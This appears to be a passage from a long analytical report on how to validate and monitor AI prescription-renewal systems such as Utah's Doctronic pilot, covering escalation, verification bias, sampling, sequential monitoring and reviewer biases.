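Google DeepMind (2023) presented an early medical example called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). CoDoC uses the confidence score from an existing image-reading model to decide whether to rely on the model or on clinicians. On data from British breast screening, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two clinicians, with the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind described the setting as hypothetical, and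 CoDoC's choices did not affect any patient's care.

Later researchers also tried to help the clinician with escalated cases. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a "guided deferral" system in which a language model sends its uncertain cases to a clinician with a short text giving the main reasons for and against a diagnosis.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested both kinds of deferral on 324 chest X-rays. Up to ten radiologists had read the images, with and without help from an AI model, which made the test more realistic than most earlier work, where the human readers were simulated. The AI model and the radiologists were each about 92% accurate when working alone, and radiologists with AI help did hardly better.

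Classic deferral, in which a program chooses between the AI model and an unaided radiologist, was also 92.0% accurate, so it brought no improvement. When the program could also choose a radiologist who could see the AI model's reading, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist. The researchers suspect that classic deferral failed because the dataset was too small for the program to learn to choose well between only two readers.

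The best version was a simple program that reached 97.5% without using the X-ray. Its only input was the name of the condition in question, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. It couldn't distinguish one patient from another, so it must have learned a fixed rule for each condition. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an escalation policy that people can read, but it also means the program could not pick out an unusual patient with a common condition.

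The test had two other limitations. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled their readings into one composite expert, whereas a real service would send each case to a particular person. When the researchers repeated the experiment on two larger image collections, they also had to simulate both the AI model and the radiologists who used its help. Classic deferral reached about 95% in those collections, and deferral with optional guidance reached 98.8% and 96.9%.

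Escalation itself may also make clinicians do worse on the cases they receive. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2025) in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. On this evidence, escalation can move an error from the system to the clinician without preventing it.

Training a deferral program requires past cases that include the system's answer, the clinician's answer and the correct answer. A renewal service that reviews every escalation but few approvals will have plenty of these cases for escalations but hardly any for approvals. This imbalance also distorts measurements of how well escalation works.

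### Why escalation looks better than it is

Verification bias arises when the system's output affects which cases clinicians check. It is a familiar problem in studies of diagnostic tests. Doctors often reserve biopsies for patients who test positive, because biopsies are expensive and invasive. Researchers who count only the patients who had a biopsy will miss much of the disease that the test missed, and will overestimate the test's sensitivity.

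Escalation can create the same bias. At the middle threshold in the earlier example, the system escalates 2,800 of 10,000 requests and approves 7,200. Suppose clinicians review every escalation and a random 5% of approvals, and never make a mistake.

| | Needed a clinician | Did not need one | Total | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 300 | 2,500 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Approved | 144 | 7,056 | 7,200 | 360 |

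The system escalated 300 of the 444 requests that needed a clinician, or 68%, and wrongly approved the other 144. The reviewers find all 300 correct escalations, but they see only 360 of the approvals and find about 7 of the 144 errors, or 5%. They therefore know of only 307 requests that needed a clinician, so escalation seems to catch 300 of 307, or 98%.

If the system rightly escalates *R* requests and wrongly approves *W*, it catches *R* / (*R* + *W*) of the requests that needed escalation. When reviewers check only a fraction *q* of approvals, it appears to catch *R* / (*R* + *qW*), so the system looks better as the sample shrinks. If *R* is twice *W*, for example, the system catches 67% but appears to catch 99.5% with a 1% sample and 100% with no sample.

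Begg and Greenes (1983) devised a correction that applies the error rate in the sample to all the approvals. Reviewers find errors in 2% of the sampled approvals, so the best estimate is that 2% of all 7,200, or 144, are wrong. Counting each sampled approval 20 times gives the same answer, because each one represents 20 approvals. If reviewers find exactly 7 errors, the estimate is 140 wrong approvals and a catch rate of 300 in 440, again 68%.

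The correction works if only the system's output affects which cases the reviewers check. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if other information about the patient also affects the selection, even the error rate within each group can be biased. For example, if a manager picks approvals with short, tidy transcripts, the sample will probably contain too few errors, and multiplying by 20 will not correct that. Random selection avoids this problem. The Utah agreement provides only for a "structured sampling approach" in the last phase, although the state has described the sampling as random.

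Cases that pharmacists or patients refer to a physician are not a random sample, so each should count once. Only approvals chosen at random from the remaining cases should get the weight of 20.

Weighting can't recover errors that a reviewer sees and accepts. It also magnifies chance variation, so the corrected catch rate is still very uncertain when the sample is small. The sample could easily have contained 3 errors instead of 7, which would have given a corrected catch rate of 83%, or 12 errors, which would have given 56%.

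### How feedback loosens a threshold

Companies also use reviewers' comments to adjust their systems. At the middle threshold, reviewers see all 2,500 needless escalations but only about 7 of the 144 wrong approvals. They therefore report about 350 needless escalations for every wrong approval, although the true ratio is about 17 to 1.

A company that responds to those comments will probably loosen the threshold. The reviewers' complaints are justified, because each needless escalation wastes a physician's time and delays a patient's medicine. Suppose the company moves to the loose threshold in the earlier table. Needless escalations fall from 2,500 to 1,540, which everyone notices. Wrong approvals rise from 144 to 184, but the number in the 5% sample rises only from about 7 to about 9, a change that could easily be chance. The uncorrected catch rate falls from 98% to 97%, while the true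 rate falls from 68% to 59%.

The next round of comments will still contain far more complaints about caution than about wrong approvals, so the company may loosen the threshold again. Pressure to tighten it comes mainly from the few errors in the sample, or from a case where someone traces a patient's harm to a renewal.

Doctronic has already talked about tuning its system to approve more renewals, and the state's summary of the May results, reproduced by Human Progress, describes reducing overcaution without compromising safety as a long-term goal. This is reasonable during the pilot's first phase, because physicians can see both the renewals the system wrongly approves and those it wrongly doesn't. One-sided pressure to approve more would begin in the last phase, when physicians will see only a sample of renewals.

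The correction for verification bias can also help in setting the escalation threshold. In the example, loosening the threshold saves 1,000 reviews but adds two errors to the sample. Each sampled error counts 20 times, so the two represent 40 wrong approvals. If preventing one wrong approval is worth 30 reviews, preventing 40 is worth 1,200, which is more than the company saves. Without the correction, the two errors would count for only 60 reviews, and loosening the threshold would seem worthwhile.

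## How many decisions to review, and which

If physicians review 250 randomly chosen renewals and find nothing wrong, the system may still make mistakes. If one renewal in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 250 will contain no errors 78% of the time. A sample with no errors can only set an upper limit on the error rate, and that limit depends on the number of renewals reviewed.

### What a clean sample can rule out

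If a system errs in a share *e* of its decisions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For 250 decisions, that chance is about 5% at an error rate of 1.2%, and smaller at higher rates. Finding no errors in a random sample of 250 is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1.2%, a figure statisticians call the 95% upper bound.

If *n* reviews find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate *e* is about 3/*n*, so 1,000 such reviews give a bound of 0.3%. This is because (1 − *e*)ⁿ, the probability of finding no errors, falls to 5% when *n* times *e* is about 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

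The rule holds only if reviewers recognise every error. If they detect only a share *s* of them, the chance that a decision is wrong and a reviewer notices is *e* times *s*, so the bound rises to 3/(*ns*).

| Clean reviews | Reviewers detect all errors | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Halving the detection rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch, weakens the evidence as much as halving the sample. If reviewers catch a quarter of errors, 1,000 reviews provide only as much evidence as 250 perfect ones. The detection rate has to be measured in a separate test. For example, *Technological advances* reports that at least two Welsh laboratories mixed known positive slides into those awaiting a rapid recheck.

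When reviewers do find errors, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two and 9.2 for four. Legion Health's psychiatric renewal system can move past its first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests. Even if the physicians noticed every error, that result would be compatible with an error rate of about 3.6%, so agreement above 98% does not establish an error rate below 2%.

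The upper bound is also a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. Suppose a state has reviewed 1,000 decisions and found no errors, and it expects 100,000 renewals. The upper bound of 0.3% gives 300 errors. A calculation that starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely predicts about 100, and another common starting assumption gives about 50. If clinicians make 200 errors in the same number of renewals, the software looks worse than the clinicians under the bound but better under either forecast. The paper recommends using what is already known about the risk and keeping the full range of uncertainty in the calculation.

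### Rare errors and rarely used drugs

Suppose one decision in 5,000 is dangerous, such as renewing a blood thinner for someone with a bleeding ulcer. A review of 1,000 decisions has about an 18% chance of including at least one. If reviewers recognise half of the dangerous decisions they see, the chance of finding one is under 10%.

To show that the rate of dangerous errors is below 1 in 5,000, reviewers would need to check 15,000 decisions and find none, or 30,000 if they miss half the errors. A service that renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and reviews 5% of them would take two and a half years to complete 15,000 reviews. If the rate were 1 in 5,000, the service would have issued about 60 dangerous renewals by then, and physicians would have reviewed about three of them.

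Each drug also gets few reviews. Utah's original list had 192 drugs, so 250 reviews spread evenly would give each drug one or two. Two reviews that find no errors are compatible with an error rate as high as 78% for that drug. Patients request some drugs far more than others, which leaves even less evidence about the rest. A drug that accounts for one request in 500 has a 61% chance of being absent from the first 250.

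Utah's later rule, which requires review of 250 prescriptions in each medication group, helps with this more for some groups than for others. In the drug list attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the class for blood thinners and related drugs has five entries, while the class for inflammation and pain has about 50, including asthma inhalers, allergy tablets and the lupus drug hydroxychloroquine. If those are the groups the state uses, 250 reviews would give each drug in the larger class an average of five, and five reviews that find no errors are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%.

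These figures are too pessimistic because they treat each drug separately. The system reads every label and checks every patient's identity in much the same way, so a review of one drug gives some evidence about those steps for all the others. It gives little evidence about whether the system can identify the blood test a different drug requires.

### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of review. A stratified sample is drawn at random within groups of decisions, such as drug classes, which guarantees that small groups are included. A risk-targeted sample includes more cases from the groups where errors are more likely or more harmful, and may leave out the other groups.

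Suppose a system issues 10,000 renewals. Of these, 1,000 are for high-risk drugs and 5% of them are wrong. The other 9,000 are for safer drugs and 1% of them are wrong. That makes 140 errors, or 1.4%. Physicians have time for 1,000 reviews and recognise every error. On average they would find:

| Sample | High-risk renewals reviewed | Other renewals reviewed | Errors found | Errors as share of sample |
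|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 100 | 900 | 14 | 1.4% |
| Half from each group | 500 | 500 | 30 | 3.0% |
| High-risk only | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |

Targeting high-risk renewals is better for correcting errors because it finds more of them for the same work. But only the simple random sample gives the overall error rate directly. The half-and-half sample has to be weighted, because each high-risk review represents two renewals and each other review represents 18. The 25 high-risk errors then count as 50 and the five others as 90, which gives the correct total of 140. Weighting can't produce the overall rate from the high-risk sample, because that sample includes no renewals from the other group.

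The half-and-half sample estimates the high-risk error rate about three times as precisely as the simple random sample. Its estimate of the overall rate is slightly less precise, because each extra error found among the safer drugs adds 18 to the estimated total number of errors. A state that wants to know whether blood thinners are safe to renew automatically should accept that small loss of precision.

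Like the correction for verification bias, these weights work only if reviewers see a random sample of cases from each group, so neither the vendor nor the reviewers should choose the cases. The Utah agreement does not specify who draws the sample in the last phase. It would be safer for the state to draw it from a complete list of decisions, and for the company to report every selected case that nobody reviewed.

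### Re-reading cervical smears

Cervical screening laboratories have long reviewed a sample of the results they judged normal. *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), traces the current American rules to the 1980s, when news coverage of poor laboratories and complaints of lax enforcement helped produce a 1988 federal law. Between 1992 and 1994 regulators closed ten laboratories as threats to public health.

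Under a rule published in eCFR, laboratories must re-read at least 10% of negative smears. They must choose these at random from the whole caseload but include smears from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The results help set each screener's workload, which may not exceed 100 slides a day.

Re-reading 10% of negative slides can catch only about 10% of the abnormalities the first reader missed, even if the second reader is perfect. The CDC gives the example of a laboratory that finds 20 abnormal slides in 1,000, then re-reads the other 980 and finds five more. The first reading missed five of the 25 abnormal slides, a false negative rate of 20%. The CDC considers a higher rate a possible sign of trouble. Yet the two readers agreed on 975 of the 980 slides, or 99.5%. If the laboratory had re-read only 10% of the 980 slides, it would have had a 59% chance of finding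 none of the five.

National figures show the same limit. *False-Negative Rate of Papanicolaou Testing* surveyed 124 Thai laboratories from 2010 to 2014. Re-reading a random 10% of negative slides found abnormalities in about 2,080 of the 330,075 smears re-read (0.63%). If the laboratories kept to the 10% sample, the slides nobody re-read probably included about nine times as many abnormal ones.

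A quick look at every slide can catch more abnormalities than a full re-reading of a sample. *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses* (Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues, 2008) compared the two approaches on 3,067 slides that a São Paulo laboratory had called negative. A 60-second check of every slide led reviewers to 77 with abnormal or suspicious cells, while full re-reading of a sample of 370 found 22. The researchers concluded that the 10% sample was inefficient, and asked why only a tenth of women should receive that level of care.

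However, the small sample gave a better estimate of how many slides were abnormal. Its 22 abnormal slides were 5.9% of those examined, which would mean about 180 among all 3,067. The quick check found fewer than half that many. The gap was wider for high-grade lesions, with four found in the 370 slides and only five in the quick check of all 3,067. These counts are small, but they suggest that a service that briefly checks every renewal may correct more errors than one that closely reviews a tenth of them, yet still badly underestimate its error rate.

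The choice of slides changes the result even more. *False Negatives and False Negative Rates*, an appendix to the CDC report, describes Inhorn and Shalkham's comparison of three groups of negative smears from one state laboratory. Second readers found abnormalities in 0.7% of a random sample, 1.5% of smears from high-risk patients, and 13.6% of smears from women who later had a serious abnormality. Only the 0.7% figure estimates how often the laboratory's negative results were wrong.

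Laboratories can use such differences to choose which smears to re-read. In *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998), researchers re-read every negative smear from clinics where more than 20% of results were abnormal, and 5% of negative smears from other clinics. They reported a false negative fraction of 5.9%, compared with 3% from re-reading a random 10% of all negative smears. The targeted method was better at finding errors. The CDC also recommends focused reviews for locating problems, but it accepts only random re-reading for calculating a laboratory's false negative rate or comparing laboratories.

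Screening can tolerate a weak check partly because women return for more tests. The CDC calculates that a laboratory that misses 25% of lesions would miss the same lesion three years in a row only 1.6% of the time, if the misses are independent. Repeated renewals give less protection, because a system that never receives a patient's blood results will probably make the same mistake again 90 days later.

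### Peer review in radiology

Radiologists have tried to make review part of ordinary work. In RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology, a radiologist who is reading a patient's new scan also scores a colleague's report on an earlier one. According to the college's *RADPEER* page, this requires no additional interpretation. However, reviewers see only patients who came back for another scan of the same area. A renewal service that checked old decisions only when patients asked for more medicine would similarly miss anyone who had stopped taking it, perhaps because of a side effect.

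The RADPEER scale runs from 1, for agreement, to 4, for an error that a radiologist should almost never make. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) cites published RADPEER studies that reported some disagreement in 2.9 to 4.4% of cases and clinically significant disagreement in 0.2 to 3.0%. In the paper's own Canadian pilot, reviewers agreed with the earlier report 99.1% of the time and found ten significant discrepancies in 1,705 reviews, or about one in 170.

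Other ways of checking radiologists give much higher figures. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants checked 993 urgent scans and disagreed with 14.5% of the trainees' reports. In 5.6% of cases the difference could have changed the patient's care. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* found initial disagreement of 26 to 37% in three studies of trauma scans, although in one of them the second reading changed care for only 2.3% of patients. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites an average error rate of 3 to 5% in daily practice and about 30% in retrospective studies.

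These gaps do not prove that RADPEER reviewers miss most errors, because trainees make more mistakes than specialists and trauma scans contain more to miss than routine ones. O'Keeffe and colleagues note that most disagreements concern an abnormality the first reader overlooked, so the disagreement rate depends on how many scans are abnormal. They also report that some observers blame a reluctance to criticise colleagues. Case mix also complicates a review of renewals, because a high agreement rate among healthy patients on stable doses is weak evidence about frail patients.

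The pilot also shows how a random sample can stop being random. Software randomly selected 2,241 cases, but the radiologists reviewed only 76% of them. One radiologist completed every assigned review and another only 26%. Some cases could not be reviewed because old images were missing, but reviewers could also postpone a case and never return to it. The researchers thought busy radiologists were likely to skip the most complex cases in RADPEER generally. If 5% of the skipped cases in the pilot had contained a discrepancy, the overall rate would have been 1.7% instead of the reported 0.7%.

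Reviewers' time limits how many decisions they can check. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* cites an estimate that double-reading 5% of just five types of scan would take a skilled radiologist more than 60 hours a year.

The profession has since become sceptical of the scores. In the ACR's *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation* (2021), Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, who led the college's work on peer learning, said that after nearly 20 years of use, scored review had not been shown to measure radiologists' performance validly. The college now also accepts peer learning, in which radiologists discuss instructive cases and keep them out of performance evaluations. Its replacement for RADPEER combines scoring with peer learning. Peer learning may correct more mistakes than scoring does, but it gives no error rate, so a regulator could not use it to decide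 whether software is ready to work alone.

### Monitoring over time

A fixed sample can also mislead if officials keep checking the results and stop when they are favorable. A system with an error rate of 1.2% has only a 5% chance of getting its first 250 decisions right. But if the company may restart the count after every error, the system will eventually get 250 decisions in a row right, after about 1,600 decisions on average.

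A sequential test avoids this by fixing the stopping rules in advance. Suppose an error rate of 1% is acceptable and 3% is not. Each wrong decision adds 54 points to a running score, and each correct one subtracts 1. The weights differ this much because a wrong decision is three times as likely at a 3% error rate as at 1%, while a correct decision is only about 2% less likely. If the score reaches 144, the officials conclude that the error rate is too high, and if it reaches −144, they accept the system. The chance of rejecting a system with a 1% error rate is then about 5%, as is the chance of accepting one with a 3% error rate. A system that makes no errors passes after 144 reviews, while one with mixed results needs more.

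That test suits a single decision, such as whether to end pre-issuance review. Once the system is running, officials need to notice if it gets worse. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can do this using the same points, but its score never falls below zero. Otherwise a long period with few errors would push the score so low that it would hide a later decline. If the alarm is set at 150 points, three errors within 15 reviews will trigger it, and so will four within 70.

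With these settings, a system whose error rate stays at 1% sets off a false alarm about once in 2,800 reviews. If the rate jumps to 3%, the chart takes about 190 reviews on average to raise the alarm. A service that reviews 5% of renewals would process 3,800 renewals in that time, about 114 of them wrongly. If reviewers notice only half the errors, the chart takes about 860 reviews to detect the same jump. A lower alarm level would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

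Sampling detects changes too slowly at small services. Doctronic's system completed fewer than 600 renewals in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, a 10% sample would provide six or seven reviews a month, and the chart would need more than two years to detect a jump from 1% to 3%. A service that small should keep reviewing every decision, which would mean fewer than 70 cases a month.

### When to restart the count

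These calculations all assume that the reviewed decisions came from the system now in use. If a company's 250 clean reviews are split evenly across five substantially different versions, each version has only 50, and the upper bound for the latest is about 6%.

The Utah agreement describes regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety parameters, and "feedback loops" that use patients' outcomes to train the AI. It does not require the count of reviewed cases to restart after an update. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish when a pilot changed phase and which results justified the change. That disclosure could easily include the software version that produced those results.

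American laboratories that run automated clotting tests must test control samples every eight hours and whenever they change a reagent, the chemical that makes the test work. If a control fails, the laboratory must examine all patient results since the last acceptable run. Similarly, after an alarm at a prescription-renewal service, physicians should review the renewals issued since the last satisfactory check, because patients may still be taking those drugs.

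Restarting the whole count of reviewed decisions makes sense when a change could affect any decision, such as a new underlying language model or a rewritten patient interview. A new rule for one drug should restart the count only for that drug and any others the rule affects. Correcting a pharmacy's address should not restart the count. When a company loosens its escalation threshold, physicians should concentrate on the requests the old version would have escalated, because the earlier sample of approvals contained none of them.

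Companies can reduce the amount of review needed after a restart by running the new version on stored cases and having physicians review every decision that changes. This works well for the final step, in which the system approves or escalates a completed request. It works less well for the interview, because the new version may include different questions, and the stored cases don't contain patients' answers to them.

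The count may also need to restart even when the software hasn't changed. A new mix of patients can undermine past reviews, just as it can undermine an escalation threshold, so a service that opens to nursing homes needs a separate count for their residents. A new safety warning about a drug can make it wrong to renew a prescription that was correctly renewed the day before. Performance in real use can also differ from performance in tests before sale, which is one reason the American College of Radiology plans to accredit radiology AI, according to *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* in Radiology Business.

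Under strict restart rules, a company that would lose credit for 900 completed reviews by correcting how its system handles a dangerous drug interaction has a reason to delay the fix. Regulators could allow urgent safety fixes immediately, keep counting earlier reviews for unaffected drugs, and require physicians to approve renewals of the affected drug in advance until the new version has its own evidence.

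## What the reviewer can see, and what hindsight adds

A reviewer who reads only the information the system collected can judge whether the decision follows from it, but not whether the information is complete or true.

Suppose a 70-year-old man asks to renew lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that the kidneys clear. Blood tests at a hospital clinic last month showed that his creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, had doubled in a year and that his potassium was high. Lisinopril can raise potassium further, to a level that disturbs the heart's rhythm, so a physician who saw those results would reduce or stop the drug and repeat the tests. But the clinic's letter hasn't reached him, he feels well, and he truthfully tells the chatbot that nobody has diagnosed a kidney problem. His label matches the dispensing record, nothing triggers an escalation, and the system renews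 the drug for 90 days.

Three days later a physician reviews the case. The chatbot asked sensible questions, the answers raise no concern and the dose is ordinary, so the physician accepts the renewal. The system and the physician are both wrong, but the case counts as an agreement. A more sceptical physician would read the same answers and probably accept the renewal too, so automation bias plays no part in the error.

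Cases like this limit the detection rate however good the reviewers are. Suppose 200 of 10,000 renewals are wrong, but only 120 of the mistakes are visible in the system's own record. A reviewer who spots every visible mistake has a detection rate of 60%, and one who spots three-quarters of them has a rate of 45%. A larger sample doesn't remove this limit, because even a reviewer who read all 10,000 cases and spotted every visible mistake would put the error rate at 1.2% instead of 2%. For some dangers, such as high potassium in a patient who feels well, the visible share may be close to zero. In that case, clean reviews are not evidence that the system handles those dangers safely, however many there are.

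Reviewers can sometimes tell that something is missing. In Utah's May results, for example, the first physicians wanted more information before accepting a renewal. The second physicians usually thought it unnecessary, but no one could tell which of them was right without that information.

### The Utah memorandum on health records

In a memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record. The office acknowledged that the dispensing record the system gets from Surescripts does not reliably include creatinine and other laboratory values, blood pressure trends, or diagnoses a patient may not volunteer, such as new kidney disease. A prescription may also still look active in that record even though a specialist stopped the drug at a recent visit.

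The office then argued that many ordinary renewals rest on equally little information. Emergency doctors often rely on Surescripts or the patient's account. In primary care, a covering clinician may work through a queue of refill requests with little attention to recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they don't have, and Utah lets pharmacists dispense some emergency refills from the pharmacy's file alone. Requiring Doctronic to have full records would therefore hold it to a standard that several other services don't meet.

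This is a reasonable argument about fairness, though the office conceded that precise national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited. It also made the larger concession that emergency doctors can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them. Doctronic's pilot deals with chronic disease, where the history matters most because the right dose depends on changes that "neither a single Surescripts pull nor a single AI-mediated interaction reliably captures".

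The argument also doesn't help validate the system. If busy clinicians overlook failing kidneys when they renew prescriptions from sparse records, they will also overlook them when they review the chatbot's renewals from similar records. The agreement rate will therefore be high whether the two services are equally safe or equally unsafe.

The office set out three options. Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. The office worried that this would shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Option C would leave the pilot unchanged. The office recommended Option B, under which Doctronic must suggest record retrieval or the free appointment on the patient's first or second visit. A patient who declines both can still get the renewal, but Doctronic must record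 the reason.

One of the office's reasons was that the pilot already excluded the drugs for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. The same memorandum casts doubt on this by proposing to require a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and current laboratory values before release for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. Those rules would close much of the blind spot for these four drugs. The memorandum proposes nothing similar for other blood pressure drugs, although it names creatinine as relevant to those the kidneys clear.

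The office also pointed out that a physician reviews every renewal in phase one. This review protects patients against mistakes the physician can see, but if the physician has only the interview and the dispensing record, it can't supply a missing creatinine result.

Option B could still produce useful evidence, since it would create one group of patients with retrieved records and another without. A higher objection rate in the group with records would suggest that reviewers were missing errors in the group without them. The comparison would be rough, because people who agree to share their records may differ in health from those who refuse.

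### Errors in histories taken by AI

The interview itself can go wrong in several ways, and a reviewer has a better chance of noticing some of them than others.

A chatbot may fail to ask an important question. In *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people act out 66 primary care cases. For each case, physicians had listed the facts a good history should cover. The best version of the chatbot covered 72.3% of them, and a version with minimal instructions and no step-by-step reasoning covered just over half. The researchers used a small open model and cut off any interview that reached 15 turns, so the best current systems probably do better. But the physicians who scored the transcripts had a list of what the patient could have revealed, which reviewers of real cases don't have.

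A study of real patients was more encouraging. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE chatbot interviewed 100 people before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic, without access to their health records. Physicians rated 98 of the transcripts and found the past medical history inadequate in two, the family history in four and the medication history in one. These ratings suggest that AMIE seldom left out questions the physicians thought important. They are weaker evidence that the patients' answers were right, since a physician reading a transcript cannot notice a condition the patient forgot to mention.

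Fluent conversation may also hide an incomplete medical history. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) examined 20 video consultations by an AI system and found that it could remain fluent while omitting questions that mattered for a specific condition. The study did not find this pattern among its human clinicians, whose fluency varied with their confidence about the condition. A reviewer who has learned to treat hesitation as a warning sign will not get that sign from the AI when it omits such questions.

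Patients may also tell a machine less. Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions*, asked 500 people to describe the symptoms of common conditions for either a chatbot or a physician to read. Those who expected a chatbot wrote reports that were less useful for judging urgency. The difference in length was small, about 228 characters against 255, according to Mishra (2026), in *Incomplete Symptom Reporting to AI May Affect Health Assessments, Study Suggests*. The participants were imagining their symptoms, and a chatbot could recover some of the missing detail by asking follow-up questions. The researchers recommend that chatbots do this, as Bartsch reported for the University of Würzburg.

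If the reviewer reads a summary instead of the conversation, the summary can introduce errors of its own. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Of 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified error. The errors were concentrated in allergies and medicines, invented details of the patient's identity, and physical examinations supposedly performed over the telephone. The error rate depends heavily on the standard used to confirm an error. When the researchers gave the same AI checker a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Unlike a scribe, a renewal chatbot conducts the interview itself, but it could make the same kinds of mistake when it summarises the conversation.

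Automated checks offer only partial protection. In the Utah pilot, a language model reviews every conversation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared eight ways of using a language model to check clinical notes against transcripts. When a note contained added or altered material, the checkers scored it lower than a correct note 79 to 94% of the time. When a note left something out, they scored it lower only 50 to 63% of the time (chance is 50%). They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But comparing a note with a transcript cannot reveal a fact that the patient never mentioned.

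Human histories have gaps as well. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) found that in simulated interviews, clinicians left 50% of the assessment items unclear or unaddressed, compared with 22% for the AI. In *Performance of artificial intelligence in the collection of patient history*, Besnier, Bonnet and Coudert (2026) had French general practitioners take histories from 942 new patients while an AI scribe listened. The scribe recorded 2,484 items of general medical history and the doctors recorded 1,707. Across all types of history, the doctors judged about 92% of the scribe's items reliable but kept only half, often because the rest were trivial. No outsider checked those judgements, but the study still suggests that a doctor's notes shouldn't be treated as the complete truth.

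### Judging a decision by its result

Reviewers may also know the outcome of a case, which can bias their judgment. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning what happened, that it was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result.

Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), gave students short accounts of historical events and of patients in therapy, each with four possible outcomes. Some students learned no outcome. Others read a final sentence saying that one of the four had happened, which was false for most of them. All then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had occurred, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

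Fischhoff then told 80 other students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The average increase was still 9.2 points. A third group, asked to guess the answers of students who had not known the outcome, overestimated by 8.7 points.

FORRT's replication database page, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work and two failures. Chen and colleagues ran the successful one in 2021 with 890 participants, repeating the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. A 2025 study, one of the two failures, concluded that the original findings had low replicability. Fischhoff's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much a physician's judgement would shift.

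*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) is more directly relevant because its subjects were physicians. The researchers asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which anaesthesia had injured a patient. For each case they wrote a second version, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. They randomly divided the cases into two sets and did not tell the reviewers the purpose of the study.

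Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. The reviewers relied on their own sense of reasonable practice, so a written checklist might have reduced the effect. The study did not measure how reviewers treat a decision that seems to have done no harm, because all the patients had suffered some injury.

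Reviewers usually see a renewal a few days after it is made, when most patients harmed by it will not yet show any sign of harm. The lack of visible harm probably makes a doubtful decision easier to accept. The same decision is likely to look worse if the reviewer knows the patient was injured.

Suppose a system renews apixaban for 100 patients who all told the chatbot that they recently started taking aspirin. The combination increases the risk of bleeding, and the Utah memorandum proposes sending such requests to a physician. Two of the patients bleed. In an extreme case, reviewers object to those two renewals and accept the other 98, which gives an agreement rate of 98%. But the system made the same decision on the same information every time, so if those two renewals were wrong when the system issued them, the other 98 were too.

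Outcomes can still be legitimate evidence. If the man taking lisinopril collapses and the hospital then finds last month's blood test, the reviewer should change the verdict, because the result already existed on the day of the renewal. An ulcer that developed a week later shouldn't change the verdict, since nobody could have found it that day. The reviewer should judge a decision by what someone could have known at the time, which may include information the system didn't have. By that standard, the lisinopril renewal was wrong even though it followed from the system's information.

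### Giving reviewers less information, and more

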